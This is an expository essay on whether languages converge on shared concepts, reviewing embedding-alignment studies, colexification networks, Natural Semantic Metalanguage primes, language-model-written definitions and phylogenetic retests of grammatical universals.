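These numbers look low partly because the method is noisy. When Thompson and colleagues compared English with itself, using embeddings from two different collections of English text, the average alignment was .53. The score for "dog" across languages is about 70 percent of that average. But the scores within English ranged from 0 for "rustle" to .98 for "thirty", so the average is a rough standard for any one word. A low score for "branch" could mean that the word's meaning varies across languages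 or that the method measures it badly.

The English benchmark is also a small experiment in convergence, because the program that produces the embeddings is an artificial learner. The benchmark compares two such learners trained on different English texts. Even with a shared language, their measures of which words are alike matched only moderately.

The researchers sorted the meanings into 21 domains. Quantity, time and kinship had the highest average alignment. Household items had the lowest, followed by basic actions and technology, then motion. Thompson and colleagues stress that concrete meanings did no better than abstract ones, which they regard as a problem for the view that words label categories everyone perceives. The ranking fits that view somewhat better than they suggest. Animals came fifth and the physical world seventh, well above household items, as the view would predict,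 since people design furniture but not animals. However, farming and vegetation came fifth from the bottom, and "branch" and "feather" should be easy cases if nature supplies the boundaries.

### The link with culture

Thompson and colleagues found that alignment was lower between languages whose speakers live further apart or have less similar cultures. This suggests that low alignment isn't only noise, which should affect every pair of languages about equally. The researchers measured cultural similarity from 92 traits that don't involve language, such as how a society gets its food and how it organizes marriage. Among the Indo-European languages, which include English, Hindi and Russian, more closely related languages also aligned better. The effect of culture remained after they controlled for distance and language history. Together, culture, history and geography accounted for about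 36 percent of the variation in alignment between languages.

The link with culture was strongest for food and drink (a correlation of .29), time (.27), animals (.26) and the body (.23). It makes sense that herders and fishers write about food and animals differently. The result for the body is more surprising, since human bodies are much the same everywhere. The researchers suggest that metaphors may contribute, because many peoples describe a society as a body with a head.

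These results show that culture affects what people write, which is not quite the same as affecting their concepts. If one country's Wikipedia has many articles about dog breeding and another's has many about stray dogs, "dog" will have different neighbors in the two languages even if their speakers agree about every animal they meet. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that embeddings leave out most of what people learn from handling things. They argue that their method therefore underestimates the differences, because any that never show up in language can only lower alignment. But people could also share the experiences that text leaves out, such as holding a leash, which most dog owners have done and few write about.

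Translated text can also exaggerate agreement between languages. Wikipedia editors translate articles, and although the researchers repeated the analysis on film subtitles, many of those are translations too. An embedding trained on translated text picks up some of the original language's associations, so the two languages' embeddings are less independent than they seem.

### Why the two methods disagree

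Youn and colleagues recorded which meanings can share a word, while Thompson and colleagues measured how people use words. Words can have the same possible meanings but be used differently. For example, two languages might each have a word that can mean both "moon" and "month". Speakers of one language might regularly use the word in both senses, while speakers of the other have a newer word for the month and use the old one in that sense mainly in proverbs. The two words would look alike in a colexification network, since a dictionary lists both senses for each, but different words would appear near them in ordinary text.

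The choice of languages could also explain the conflict. The 41 languages in the text study include close relatives such as Danish and Norwegian, which Youn and colleagues avoided. To check this, Thompson and colleagues calculated a second alignment score from colexifications in *The Database of Cross-Linguistic Colexifications* (Rzymski, Tresoldi and colleagues, 2020). This score had no significant relationship with cultural similarity, just as Youn and colleagues had found, so the method must account for at least part of the conflict.

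People's judgments can help in choosing between the scores. Thompson and colleagues compared alignment with people's ratings of how similar two words are in meaning, and found a correlation of .33 for 201 pairs of Dutch and English words and .29 for 192 pairs of Japanese and English words. Alignment explained 6.5 times as much of the variation in the Dutch and English ratings as the score from colexifications did. It was also better at predicting how consistently people name pictures, and was lower for words whose naming consistency differed more between languages. For example, all the Spanish speakers in one study called a picture of a clothes hanger *percha*, but only a third of the Italian speakers used the most common Italian name.

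The ratings thus favor the text method as a measure of whether two words mean the same thing today. But the correlation is .33, so alignment explains only about 11 percent of the variation in the ratings. Averaging the words in each of 15 domains raised the correlation to .60, so the ranking of domains is more reliable than the score of any single word.

Both findings may well be true, but of different things. Words may acquire new senses along similar paths everywhere, because people everywhere notice that the moon marks the months, while the everyday use of those words depends on how people live. Thompson and colleagues accept this possibility. If so, some connections between concepts are available to learners in any human culture, but the culture affects which ones matter most.

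Later dictionary work suggests that even the most common extensions of word meaning are far from universal. Liang, Xu and Ran (2024), in *Shared structure of fundamental human experience revealed by polysemy network*, collected the senses of 60 basic words in 61 languages. They found the most widespread extension, from "foot" to "leg" or "sole", in 32 languages. The word for "head" also means the top part of something in 18, and the word for "heart" also means a center in 13. Many other extensions occurred in only one or a few languages. For example, the word for "water" can refer to the slope of a roof in Spanish, self-respect in Arabic and a lotus in Bengali.

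Liang and colleagues conclude that the connections are generally independent of any particular language. But they left out senses that require knowledge of a specific culture, such as the Chinese use of "fire" for a health condition. They also left out the words for fish and mountains because not every people lives near them. These choices are reasonable for a study of shared experience, but they make the result look more universal than the full dictionaries would. The links found also depend on the database. They found that "hand" can mean "control" in seven of their languages, including Arabic, Czech and Turkish, but the larger colexification database does not link the two.

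Colexification can also reveal cultural differences. Jackson and colleagues (2019) applied it to words for emotions and found both cultural variation and universal structure. Youn and colleagues may have found no effect of culture because they had only 81 languages, or because landscapes and stars differ less between cultures than feelings do. Yet emotion was one of the domains in which Thompson and colleagues found the weakest link between alignment and cultural similarity. Each method seems to detect differences that the other misses, so neither can show that a domain is free of cultural influence.

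### Whether concrete words vary less

Thompson and colleagues found no significant relationship between alignment and how concrete a meaning is, but Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023) found a strong one in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*. They used Wikipedia in 35 languages and 38,500 essays that native speakers of 35 languages wrote in English for a language test. They divided words into ten groups, from the most abstract to the most concrete, and correlated the distances between the words in each group across languages. These distances were more similar across languages for more concrete groups, with a correlation between concreteness and similarity of .82 for Wikipedia and .78 for the essays.

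Lewis and colleagues attribute the difference to their larger sample and broader comparison. For Wikipedia, they drew 10,000 words from across the vocabulary and compared both near and distant pairs, whereas the earlier study used only each word's 100 nearest neighbors. They also report a small negative relationship between concreteness and alignment when they repeated the earlier analysis. This is hard to reconcile with their main result, unless they meant that concrete words vary less.

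The strong correlations need some caution because they describe ten group averages, which hide most of the variation between individual words. Languages may also agree more easily on some groups than on others. A set of concrete words contains several foods and several body parts, and almost any language will place the foods close together and far from the body parts. Easy pairs like these may inflate the correlation for concrete words, as they could with the containers. Abstract words such as "injustice" and "democracy" may all be moderately related, so small differences affect their correlation more. Concrete meanings probably do vary somewhat less, but it is uncertain how much less.

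Lewis and colleagues also retested the 22 meanings that Youn and colleagues had used. For 20 of them, languages spoken closer together had more similar patterns of use. Differences in the physical environment predicted the patterns for only six. Geography therefore affects how people use these words, even though the colexification network showed no clear effect of geography.

Another result may matter more for convergence. When the researchers grouped words into clusters by meaning, languages agreed more about distances within a cluster than about distances between clusters. To give a hypothetical example using clusters from the study, most languages might place food words near each other and religious words near each other, but differ on whether religion is closer to music or to war. Correlations within clusters were only slightly higher on average than those between clusters, by .058 in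 the essays and .038 in Wikipedia, though the gap grew when the researchers used more and smaller clusters. Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis can take some comfort from this, because the hypothesis requires learners to find the same clusters but not to associate religion with the same things.

The essays help rule out mistranslation, because everyone wrote in English and answered questions from the same set. Essays by people who shared a native language still resembled one another more than essays by people who didn't, though the resemblance was weaker among the better essays. Lewis and colleagues think writers carry over a "semantic accent" from their first language. But a student from Athens also draws on experience of Greek schools, food and holidays, so we can't tell from the essays how much of the resemblance comes from language and how much from country.

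### Calendars and counting

Many of the best-aligned words in Thompson and colleagues' ranking belong to systems that people invented. "Tuesday" and its Danish translation *tirsdag* align closely because both have the other weekdays as their nearest neighbors, followed by words such as "week" and "evening" and the names of the months. No natural cycle marks the seven-day week the way daylight marks the day, and English and Danish speakers share the week because it spread from one society to another. High alignment is therefore weaker evidence for natural abstractions than it would be if the best-aligned meanings were the ones that the world divides most sharply.

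Words appear to rank higher when they belong to a tightly organized system. Each weekday has a fixed place among seven, and "daughter" differs from "son" by gender and from "mother" by generation. Once a community adopts such a system, the system determines how its words relate. Two learners who acquired the same system will then show high alignment, whatever its origin. Their scores therefore can't distinguish a word based on a natural cycle, such as "day", from one based on a convention, such as "Tuesday".

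Number words depend partly on arithmetic and partly on convention. Any learner that counts could discover that ten is twice five. But ten, a hundred and a thousand have a special place because we count in tens, which is one system among several. Danish still has traces of counting in twenties. Its word for 60, *tres*, comes from three times twenty, and its word for 70, *halvfjerds*, from three and a half times twenty. These irregular words align slightly but significantly less well with other languages than the other Danish number words do. Yet a Dane and an American who each count out seventy coins will have the same number, so a difference in alignment need not be a difference in concepts.

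Low alignment is equally ambiguous. The Hungarian word *hét* means both "seven" and "week", which lowers its alignment score even though Hungarians don't confuse the two. Thompson and colleagues also leave open the possibility that common words combine simpler meanings shared by all languages. If so, the words could vary across languages while the simpler meanings stayed the same.

These studies compared dozens of peoples who differed in language, culture and place but all had human bodies and minds and lived under the same sun and moon. The results suggest that learners with this much in common will agree on many connections between meanings, especially within a domain. But close agreement in how two learners use words can't show that their categories come from the world, because both may have inherited those categories from a shared cultural source, such as the same calendar.

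## A proposed list of meanings expressed in every language

Words for bottles, feathers and family members vary across languages, but their meanings may all be combinations of simpler ones that every language shares. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka has looked for these simpler meanings since the early 1970s. She and Cliff Goddard lead a research program called the Natural Semantic Metalanguage, or NSM. They claim that about 65 meanings, among them I, YOU, WANT, KNOW, GOOD and BECAUSE, have an exact expression in every language and can define all other words. They call these meanings semantic primes and write them in capitals.

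If the proposal is right, people can disagree about which objects count as bottles and still share all the meanings they need to explain the disagreement to one another. Different peoples would have converged on these basic meanings, but not on the concepts they build from them.

### Two tests for a prime

The case for primes starts from circular definitions. A dictionary that explains "big" as "large" and "large" as "big" is useless to a reader who knows neither word. Goddard (2002), in *The Search for the Shared Semantic Core of All Languages*, argues that if we always explain words with simpler ones, we must eventually reach some that nothing simpler can explain. A candidate for this core must pass two tests:

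- Indefinability: nobody can paraphrase it in simpler terms.
- Universality: every language has an expression with the same meaning.

SAY illustrates the test of indefinability. One possible definition of "X said something to Y" is "X did something because X wanted Y to know something." This fails because it also covers a woman who leaves her porch light on so that guests know she is home, and she hasn't said anything. Goddard accepts that failed definitions can't prove a meaning indefinable, so the list remains provisional.

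Boas (2025), in *Semantic frames as an empirical metalanguage for linguistic analysis*, gives these as some of the main groups on the current list:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Substantives | I, YOU, SOMEONE, SOMETHING |
| Mental predicates | THINK, KNOW, WANT, FEEL |
| Speech | SAY, WORDS, TRUE |
| Actions | DO, HAPPEN, MOVE |
| Qualities | GOOD, BAD, BIG, SMALL |
| Time and space | WHEN, NOW, WHERE, HERE |
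| Logical concepts | NOT, IF, BECAUSE |

Other meanings on the list concern quantity (ONE, TWO, ALL), life and death, and relations such as PART and KIND. The list has no terms for animals, plants, tools or colors.

The argument from circularity shows at most that each language needs some undefined words, not that every language needs the same ones. Logicians can define OR using NOT and AND, or define AND using NOT and OR, and neither choice is more basic. Wierzbicka has made similar choices. In 1972 she expressed NOT through "don't want" and IF through "imagine", but NOT and IF are now primes.

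Riemer (2006), in *Reductive Paraphrase and Meaning*, doubts that explanations need to end in the simplest words. He imagines a Georgian chemist who explains the Georgian word for water to an English speaker by writing "H2O". The formula is hardly simpler than "water", but the explanation works because the listener already knows it. Wierzbicka would answer that primes are innate, so everyone already knows them. That may be true, but the argument about circular definitions gives no independent reason to believe it.

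### How researchers look for primes in other languages

In 1994 Goddard and Wierzbicka published studies of 39 proposed primes in sixteen languages, of which only French was European. The contributors found expressions for almost all the primes in almost all the languages. Wierzbicka recalls in *“Semantic Primitives”, fifty years later* that studying such diverse languages also greatly enlarged the list. Boas reports that comparable lists now exist for about 30 languages besides English, but thinks "the jury is still out" on whether the primes are universal. Those 30 are fewer than one in 200 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages.

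The method limits the evidence for convergence more than the number of languages does. Goddard acknowledges that researchers would ideally work out the indefinable words of each language separately before comparing the results. Because this would take enormous effort, they have mostly taken a list based on English and other European languages and looked for matches elsewhere. A match in Samoan, for example, shows that its speakers can express an English distinction, but not that someone who began with Samoan would have arrived at the same list. Riemer also points out that researchers treat universality as a sign that a meaning is indefinable, and indefinability as a sign that it may be universal.

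Most of the English words on the list have several senses, and only one is the prime. The prime MOVE has the sense found in "I can't move", not the one in "Her words moved me". NSM Approach, a website for the program, offers 150 sentences for identifying primes. Riemer objects that such sentences are ambiguous too. "This person can't move" might describe someone who is paralyzed, can't change apartments or won't change her mind. One defender replied that the bodily sense is obvious, and Riemer answered that the sentence also fits an undertaker who can't lift a heavy corpse. An interviewer can clear up much of the ambiguity by acting out the situation, so it seems more a practical difficulty than a fatal one.

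### A Japanese word in eight lines

The Japanese noun *amae* has no English equivalent. Dictionaries and other sources describe it as leaning on a person's goodwill, acting spoilt, or taking another's love for granted. Wierzbicka's 1996 definition, reproduced by Riemer, describes a feeling that a person X has toward a person Y. She based part of it on the work of the Japanese psychiatrist Takeo Doi.

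| Line of the definition | What it adds |
|---|---|
| "X thinks something like this:" | *Amae* involves conscious awareness. The next six lines are X's thoughts. |
| "when Y thinks about me, Y feels something good" | X assumes a special relationship with Y. |
| "Y wants to do good things for me" | X is sure of Y's goodwill. |
| "Y can do good things for me" | Y is also able to help, which fits a parent better than a baby. |
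| "when I am near Y nothing bad can happen to me" | X feels safe with Y. |
| "I don't have to do anything because of this" | X needn't earn or repay the affection. |
| "I want to be near Y" | X seeks closeness. |
| "X feels something good because of this" | The thoughts produce a pleasant feeling. |

Wierzbicka connects the first five lines to Doi's account, but the comments on the last three are an interpretation. The definition is nearly free of words tied to one culture, although "have to" isn't a prime and would need its own paraphrase, such as "can't not". A reader who has never heard of *amae* can recognize the feeling from these lines, perhaps remembering it from childhood. This supports the claim that people can build one another's concepts from shared parts.

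The definitions of ordinary English words do not always work as well. Goddard defines one sense of "break" in three steps: someone does something to a thing, something happens to it as a result, and after this it is "not one thing any more". A smashed window fits this definition, but so does a carrot that a cook chops in two with one blow of a cleaver, and English speakers would say that she cut the carrot. The definition leaves out how predictable the place of separation is, which is the main distinction in Majid, Boster and Bowerman's study of such verbs. A longer definition might include it, but this one puts the boundary in the wrong place even though it uses only ingredients that many languages share.

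Defining many concrete words takes more than primes. Researchers may also use intermediate words, called semantic molecules, which they ideally define in primes elsewhere. Some molecules are specific to one culture, and a definition that contains one is no easier to translate than the molecule itself.

### Languages that seem to lack a prime

Benjamin Lee Whorf described Hopi, a language of Arizona, as timeless. If he were right, Hopi would lack several of the proposed primes. Goddard replies that Hopi speakers can ask when a man went home and say that something happened "at this time" or that two people set out at the same time. Their ideas about history or ritual may still differ greatly from those of English speakers, since NSM requires only that they can express these basic meanings.

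Other cases are harder to settle because one word expresses more than one prime. In Samoan, *fai* can mean either DO or SAY. Goddard argues that these are two separate meanings because the subject takes a special marker when *fai* means DO but not when it means SAY. Acehnese, an Indonesian language, has no separate word for PART, so its speakers use their word for "something" in a possessive construction, as if an English speaker called the nose "a thing of the face".

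Goddard's most extreme example is Bunuba, a language of northwestern Australia in which the verb root *ma* can express SAY, DO, THINK, FEEL or HAPPEN. The linguist Emily Knight asked speakers how they would say "I know what you said but what are you thinking?" They added a word meaning "mouth" or "words" to express saying, and the word for "head" to express thinking. Knight concluded that *ma* has separate meanings, but another linguist, Rumsey, thinks it has a single meaning that doesn't distinguish doing from saying.

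Knight's example shows that Bunuba speakers can draw the distinction when they need to. For convergence, this matters more than whether they have separate words, because people can have a concept without a word for it. But the example also makes it harder to claim that THINK is indefinable, because an expression that combines a general verb with "head" looks rather like a definition of thinking. Defenders of NSM can reply that "head" only shows which sense of *ma* the speaker intends, as "river" does in "river bank".

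### Whether a counterexample is possible

Goddard allows a word, a set phrase or part of a word to express a prime. One word may express two primes, and several words, called allolexes, may express the same one. In English, "I" and "me" are both forms of I, and "else" is a form of OTHER. Griffith University's *Chart of NSM Semantic Primes* (2017) adds that a single word can express a combination of primes. These rules are loose enough that a researcher who wants to find a prime in a language will usually find something that qualifies.

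A critic named Cattelain considered a prime problematic unless it had a unique expression. Goddard replied that no natural language has exactly one form for each meaning, and that linguists can't expect languages to suit their convenience. He also said that two words aren't allolexes if someone can paraphrase them differently. "Want" and "intend" aren't allolexes, for example, because intending also involves thinking.

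Claims that a word has two meanings have no equally clear safeguard. In Pitjantjatjara, an Australian language, *kulini* can mean both THINK and HEAR, and Goddard treats it as ambiguous because each meaning occurs in different grammatical constructions. But Riemer notes that "know" also occurs in several constructions in NSM's own definitions, such as "I know now" and "I don't know what I can do", yet NSM counts it as a single prime. If researchers applied the grammatical test consistently, KNOW would split into several meanings. If they also rely on their own judgment of whether the meanings differ, the test is no longer an independent check. A counterexample is still possible, but critics and defenders need to agree beforehand on what would count as one.

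### Checking a definition

NSM researchers check a definition by substituting it for the word and asking whether the meaning stays the same. Riemer considers this circular, because a person must already know what the word means to judge whether anything has changed. The definition of *amae* also depends on descriptions such as "coax" and "act spoilt", which are vague and specific to a culture. Another linguist could reasonably write a different definition from the same descriptions. If Japanese speakers don't recognize *amae* in the eight lines, there is no agreed way to tell whether the definition or their judgment is wrong.

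Riemer is right that universal words don't guarantee an accurate definition. But researchers can avoid the circularity by describing a range of situations and asking Japanese speakers which ones involve *amae*, then giving foreigners only the eight-line definition and asking them the same question. If the two groups chose the same situations, the definition would capture the category's boundary.

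In *Towards Universal Semantics with Large Language Models*, Baartmans, Raffel and colleagues (2025) attempt something similar with language models in place of people. They had models write definitions for 149 English words and gave each definition two scores. The legality score is 10 × (primes − molecules) / total words, so a 20-word definition with 14 primes, 2 molecules and 4 grammatical words would score 6. For the substitutability score, they hid a word in an ambiguous passage and measured how much its definition helped other models guess the word. They adjusted this score for unnecessary lines in the definition and for details it left out.

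They also trained two models of their own, called DeepNSM, on definitions that had scored well.

| Source of definitions | Words that are primes | Legality | Substitutability | Definitions that reuse the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 8% | −4.7 | 12.1 | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 4.6 | 7.0 | 1.3% |
| Larger DeepNSM model | 64% | 5.4 | 7.3 | 3.3% |

DeepNSM had the highest combined score, but the dictionary definitions were much better at helping models guess the word. Baartmans and colleagues call this misleading because dictionary definitions often reuse the word they define. Circularity can't explain the whole difference, though. Even if every circular dictionary definition had received the maximum substitutability score of 40, the others would have averaged about 9.0, above DeepNSM's 7.3. Dictionaries can also use near-synonyms, which make a word easy to guess without explaining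 it, so the result doesn't show that their definitions are more accurate. But it does cast doubt on the accuracy of definitions made from primes. GPT-4o's attempt at "rough", for example, read more like a definition of "pointy".

The researchers also translated the definitions into five languages, including Kinyarwanda and Abkhaz, and back into English. DeepNSM's definitions changed less than the dictionary's. With Kinyarwanda, the larger model's definitions scored 55.6 out of 100 for overlap with the original wording, and the dictionary's scored 35.1. But a small, untrained model whose definitions contained only 29 percent primes scored 45.0, so plain wording may account for much of the advantage. A better comparison would use equally simple English words that aren't on the list.

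The models in this study are dated, and newer ones would probably write better definitions, but they would still have learned from human text. Their use of the primes therefore could not show that a learner without that text would need them. The primes also don't stand out inside a translation model. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) found that pronouns and pointing words, a group that includes several primes, aligned less closely across 135 languages than words for people, nature or animals. This doesn't refute NSM, since words for "you" can share one basic sense and still differ in politeness or number.

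### What a solitary learner would need

If every human language can express all 65 primes, the reason may be that people everywhere talk to other people who want things, have feelings and know different facts. If a language had no way to ask what someone wants, its speakers would soon find one. In *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) likewise think that universals of meaning probably reflect the cognitive, communicative and social structure that humans share. The list might therefore describe what human conversation requires, in which case a learner that never converses could do without much of it.

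No experiment has shown which primes a machine would need if it maintained itself alone on a distant planet and had never met another agent, so the following division is a judgment.

| Need | Primes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | SOMETHING, THE SAME, OTHER, MORE, PART, KIND, HAPPEN, MOVE, BEFORE, AFTER, WHERE, NEAR, INSIDE, NOT, IF, CAN, BECAUSE | The machine has to keep track of objects, predict events and choose between actions. |
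| Uncertain | I, DO, GOOD, BAD, WANT, KNOW, SEE, LIVE, DIE | It has to act, rank outcomes and gather information, but might do so without representing that it does. |
| Doubtful | YOU, SOMEONE, PEOPLE, THINK, FEEL, SAY, WORDS | These mainly concern other individuals, their minds and their speech. |

WANT is uncertain because having a goal doesn't require a concept of wanting. A thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature without representing a desire to. A machine that plans far ahead might need to represent its own goals, especially if they can change. Even the plausible primes may not match a machine's concepts exactly. For example, it could record on a continuous scale how strongly each event influences another, with no boundary where BECAUSE begins to apply.

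The machine could probably build the rough concept of breaking from things, events, causes, and before and after. It would have little to build *amae* from, because the definition depends on what one person thinks another feels and wants. The uncertain and doubtful primes would be much more useful to an artificial learner that works among people, and it could also learn them from human speech.

The languages in these studies varied widely in grammar, vocabulary and culture, but all their speakers were human and talked to one another, and researchers tested much the same list of meanings in each language. The results suggest that human learners can build many of one another's concepts from shared parts, but a learner without a social life would have a clear need for only some of those parts.

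## Claimed universals retested for shared ancestry, contact and narrow samples

The case for a universal meaning often starts with a count of the languages that express it. This count can mislead because languages that inherited a trait from the same ancestor, or borrowed it from one another, provide fewer independent cases than their number suggests. It can also mislead when researchers study only people with similar lives, since they may miss people who do things differently. Linguists have made the most progress in correcting for shared ancestry and borrowing. When they retested 191 proposed universals of grammar, taking into account ancestry and geographic distance, fewer than a third held up.

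### How sixty languages can be six cases

The words for "two" in French, Spanish and Italian (*deux*, *dos* and *due*) all begin with *d* because they come from the Latin *duo*, so the shared letter is not evidence that the human mind favors it. The same reasoning applies to customs, categories and rules of grammar that societies share. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who in 1888 heard Edward Tylor present a comparison of customs across societies and asked how many of the cases were independent.

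Suppose 60 languages share a trait. Fifty belong to one family and inherited the trait from their common ancestor. The other ten belong to five other families, two to each, and each pair also inherited it. The 60 languages then provide at most six independent cases, or four if two of the smaller families borrowed the trait from the large one.

The count of languages without the trait needs the same correction. If another 40 languages from 20 other families lack it, 60 percent of the surveyed languages have the trait, but only six of the 26 families (23 percent) do. The trait is then a minority solution that happened to spread, even though it looked like the normal human one.

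Picking languages from different families, as Youn and colleagues did for their network of meanings, doesn't fully solve the problem of shared ancestry. Shcherbakova and colleagues (2024), in *The evolutionary dynamics of how languages signal who does what to whom*, point out that some families are more closely related than others and more likely to share features. Picking one language per family also wastes information. If languages in a large family lost a trait and regained it on three separate branches, the sample will miss those three independent events.

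### Family trees and distances

Linguists can recover such events with a family tree of languages. They build the tree mainly from basic vocabulary, such as words for body parts and relatives, because languages seldom borrow these. They then mark which languages have the trait and estimate how often languages gained and lost it along the branches. Gfeller, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Lexical Change through Cross-Linguistic Colexification Patterns*, write the two rates as follows:

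- gain = s × p
- loss = s × (1 − p)

Here s is the speed of change, and p is the long-run probability that a language has the trait. If s is 0.4 per thousand years and p is 0.75, languages without the trait gain it at a rate of 0.3 per thousand years, and languages with it lose it at a rate of 0.1. Over a long enough period, a language would have the trait three quarters of the time, whether or not its ancestor had it. Jäger and Wahle (2021) used long-run probabilities of this kind in *Phylogenetic Typology* to study word order across the world's languages.

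Many proposed universals link two traits, in the form "if a language has X, it also has Y". To test one, researchers fit two models to the same language family tree. The independent model assumes that a language's chance of gaining or losing one trait doesn't depend on whether it has the other, so it has four rates, a gain and a loss for each trait. The dependent model lets each of these rates vary with whether the language has the other trait, which makes eight. If the dependent model fits the data much better, the two traits probably evolved together.

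Borrowing needs a similar correction. The statistical model can allow languages to resemble each other more if their speakers live close together. A proposed universal then gains support only if it predicts something that ancestry and distance don't.

### Word order in four families

English speakers put the verb before its object ("kick the ball") and the preposition before its noun ("into the goal"). Japanese speakers reverse both orders. In 1963 the linguist Joseph Greenberg proposed that languages in which the verb follows the subject and object nearly always have postpositions, which come after the noun ("the goal into"). Linguists have explained such links between word orders by innate settings that control several orders at once, or by a general tendency to put the main word of each phrase on the same side.

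Dunn, Greenhill and colleagues (2011), in *Evolved structure of language shows lineage-specific trends in word-order universals*, tested these ideas on family trees covering 301 languages from four families (Austronesian, Bantu, Indo-European and Uto-Aztecan). For pairs of eight word-order features, they compared a model in which the two features evolve dependently with one in which they evolve independently. They found 19 strong dependencies, most in a single family and none in all four. The link between verb order and prepositions, for example, appeared only in Austronesian and Indo-European. They concluded that word order is mainly a product of cultural evolution and that each family has its own tendencies.

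This test is weaker evidence against convergence than it seems. Four of the eight features never varied in the Bantu languages, so the test could not detect whether they change together with other features. That left only six of the 28 pairs to test in Bantu. The other 22 could not have shown a dependency in all four families, even if the dependency was universal.

In *The evidence for word order correlations*, Dryer (2011) replied with a much wider survey. He sorted languages into groups about as closely related as the branches of Indo-European and asked what share of the groups in each part of the world have postpositions.

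| Area | Groups with object before verb | Groups with verb before object |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 88% | 22% |
| Eurasia | 94% | 43% |
| Southeast Asia and Oceania | 93% | 0% |
| Australia and New Guinea | 96% | 17% |
| North America | 100% | 15% |
| South America | 98% | 33% |

Dryer's test assumes that the six areas are independent, but not that the languages within them are. If verb order had no connection with postpositions, the same column would have the higher number in all six areas one time in 32, as often as six coin flips all land the same way. This is modest evidence by itself, but the test ignores the size of the differences, which are very large here.

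He also argued that the tree method misses a link if one order is common everywhere. Among groups that put the verb before its object, 118 place relative clauses after the noun ("the dog that barked") and only three place them before it. Groups with the opposite verb order divide more evenly, 70 to 59. Two preferences together would produce this pattern, one for putting relative clauses after nouns and one for matching the verb order. Dunn and colleagues counted languages that follow only the first preference as evidence against any link. Dryer agreed with them, however, that factors other than cognition influence word order more than cognition does.

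### 191 proposed universals

Two members of Dunn's team, Russell Gray and Simon Greenhill, later took part in a far larger test. Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues (2025), in *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses*, began with an archive of more than 2,000 proposed universals. They kept the ones they could test with Grambank, a database of grammatical features in 2,430 languages, and split the more complicated claims into simple ones of the form "if X, then Y". They tested each of the resulting 191 claims on between 329 and 2,226 languages.

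Of the 191 claims, 174 passed a test that treated every language as an independent case. When the test also included each language's position on a global family tree, its distance from other languages and its region of the world, 89 passed. A second test compared dependent and independent models of change for these 89 claims, and 60 passed. These 60 made up 31 percent of the original claims, but the share varied greatly with the kind of claim.

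| Kind of universal | Example of a claim | Tested | Passed both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | If nouns take case endings, some pronouns do too | 30 | 24 (80%) |
| Narrow word order | If the verb follows subject and object, the language has postpositions | 65 | 24 (37%) |
| Broad word order | If adjectives take the form of relative clauses, the verb tends to come between subject and object | 72 | 8 (11%) |
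| Other | If possessed nouns agree with their possessors, verbs agree with subjects | 24 | 4 (17%) |

In hierarchical universals, a rarer feature implies a more common one of the same kind. English fits the example even though it lacks the rarer feature. It distinguishes "he" from "him" but has no such endings on nouns like "dog". Verkerk and colleagues suspect that hierarchical universals did well partly because they are specific. Sweeping claims about a whole language, such as one that links all its prefixes or suffixes to the position of its prepositions, usually failed. But many narrow claims failed too, including the one about adjectives in the table.

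Verkerk and colleagues conclude that many proposed universals are artifacts of relatedness and contact. Some surely are, but a claim failed the first test if its estimated effect was too uncertain to rule out zero, which can also happen to a real but weak tendency once the number of independent cases shrinks. They also set a strict threshold for the second test. Passing is therefore better evidence for the 60 claims that passed than failing is against the other 131. Most of the 89 don't depend on the details of the global tree, since 67 also passed when the researchers used simple family membership instead.

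Among the surviving patterns, which include hierarchical and narrow word-order universals, languages in different families and regions also changed toward the predicted combination more often than away from it. Dunn and colleagues were right that inheritance explains much of the agreement among languages, but their stronger claim that the tendencies are specific to particular families now looks wrong for at least several dozen patterns.

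Grammar is only a proxy for concepts here. A language that puts its verbs last doesn't divide the world differently from English, and a learner couldn't infer where verbs belong from anything in the environment. The retest shows that correcting for ancestry and contact can cut tallies of human agreement by about half, but it doesn't estimate how many universal categories would survive the same correction.

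### The same method applied to word meanings

Gfeller and colleagues studied concepts more directly, using language family trees to study colexification, the use of one word for more than one meaning. The German *Mann* means both "man" and "husband", while English, a close relative, has a separate word for each. Using dictionary data for 156 Austronesian, Indo-European and Uralic languages, the researchers estimated how quickly such pairings appear and disappear, and how common each would be in the long run.

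They expected strongly associated meanings to share a word more often and for longer. They measured association with a task in which people see a word such as "arm" and say whatever word comes to mind, perhaps "hand". In the table, a positive number means that stronger association raises the long-run probability or the speed of change. An effect is clear only if its 95 percent interval, in brackets, excludes zero.

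| Family | Pairs of meanings | Effect on long-run probability | Effect on speed of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austronesian | 140 | 2.38 (1.57 to 3.19) | −1.33 (−1.82 to −0.84) |
| Indo-European | 332 | 0.87 (0.55 to 1.20) | −0.46 (−2.69 to 0.39) |
| Uralic | 84 | 0.78 (−0.38 to 1.94) | −1.33 (−2.58 to −0.19) |

Neither effect was clear in all three families, and nor were the effects of the other influences tested, how often people use the words and how readily languages borrow them. Gfeller and colleagues infer that both general tendencies and family-specific factors affect word meanings. But the Uralic result for long-run probability is weak evidence of a family difference. Its estimate is close to the Indo-European one but less certain, because the Uralic data are sparser. In simulations with about that much data, their method missed a fifth of the real effects on long-run probability.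 The gap between Austronesian and Indo-European is stronger evidence, since their intervals don't overlap, but the pairs of meanings also differed between families.

The study thus offers some support for the idea that people keep joining the same related meanings and don't merely inherit old pairings. It corrected for shared ancestry among the languages, but it didn't model borrowing between neighbors, and it included only pairs of meanings that share a word in at least five languages of a family. The scores for how closely meanings are associated also came from a narrow sample, made up entirely of speakers of English, Dutch and Spanish. If Samoans associate different things with arms, the scores would not reflect that.

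### WEIRD samples

In 2010 the psychologists Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan argued that behavioral scientists often generalize about humanity from participants in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies, and that these people are often unusual by world standards. Research on concepts has a similar history. In *Implications of Grounded Cognition for Conceptual Processing Across Cultures*, Barsalou (2023) writes that concept researchers often begin with principles likely to hold in their own language and culture, though this doesn't commit them to thinking everyone is alike. He thinks people build concepts from the situations they experience, so different ways of life should produce different concepts. Even researchers who expect such differences need participants from other cultures to study them.

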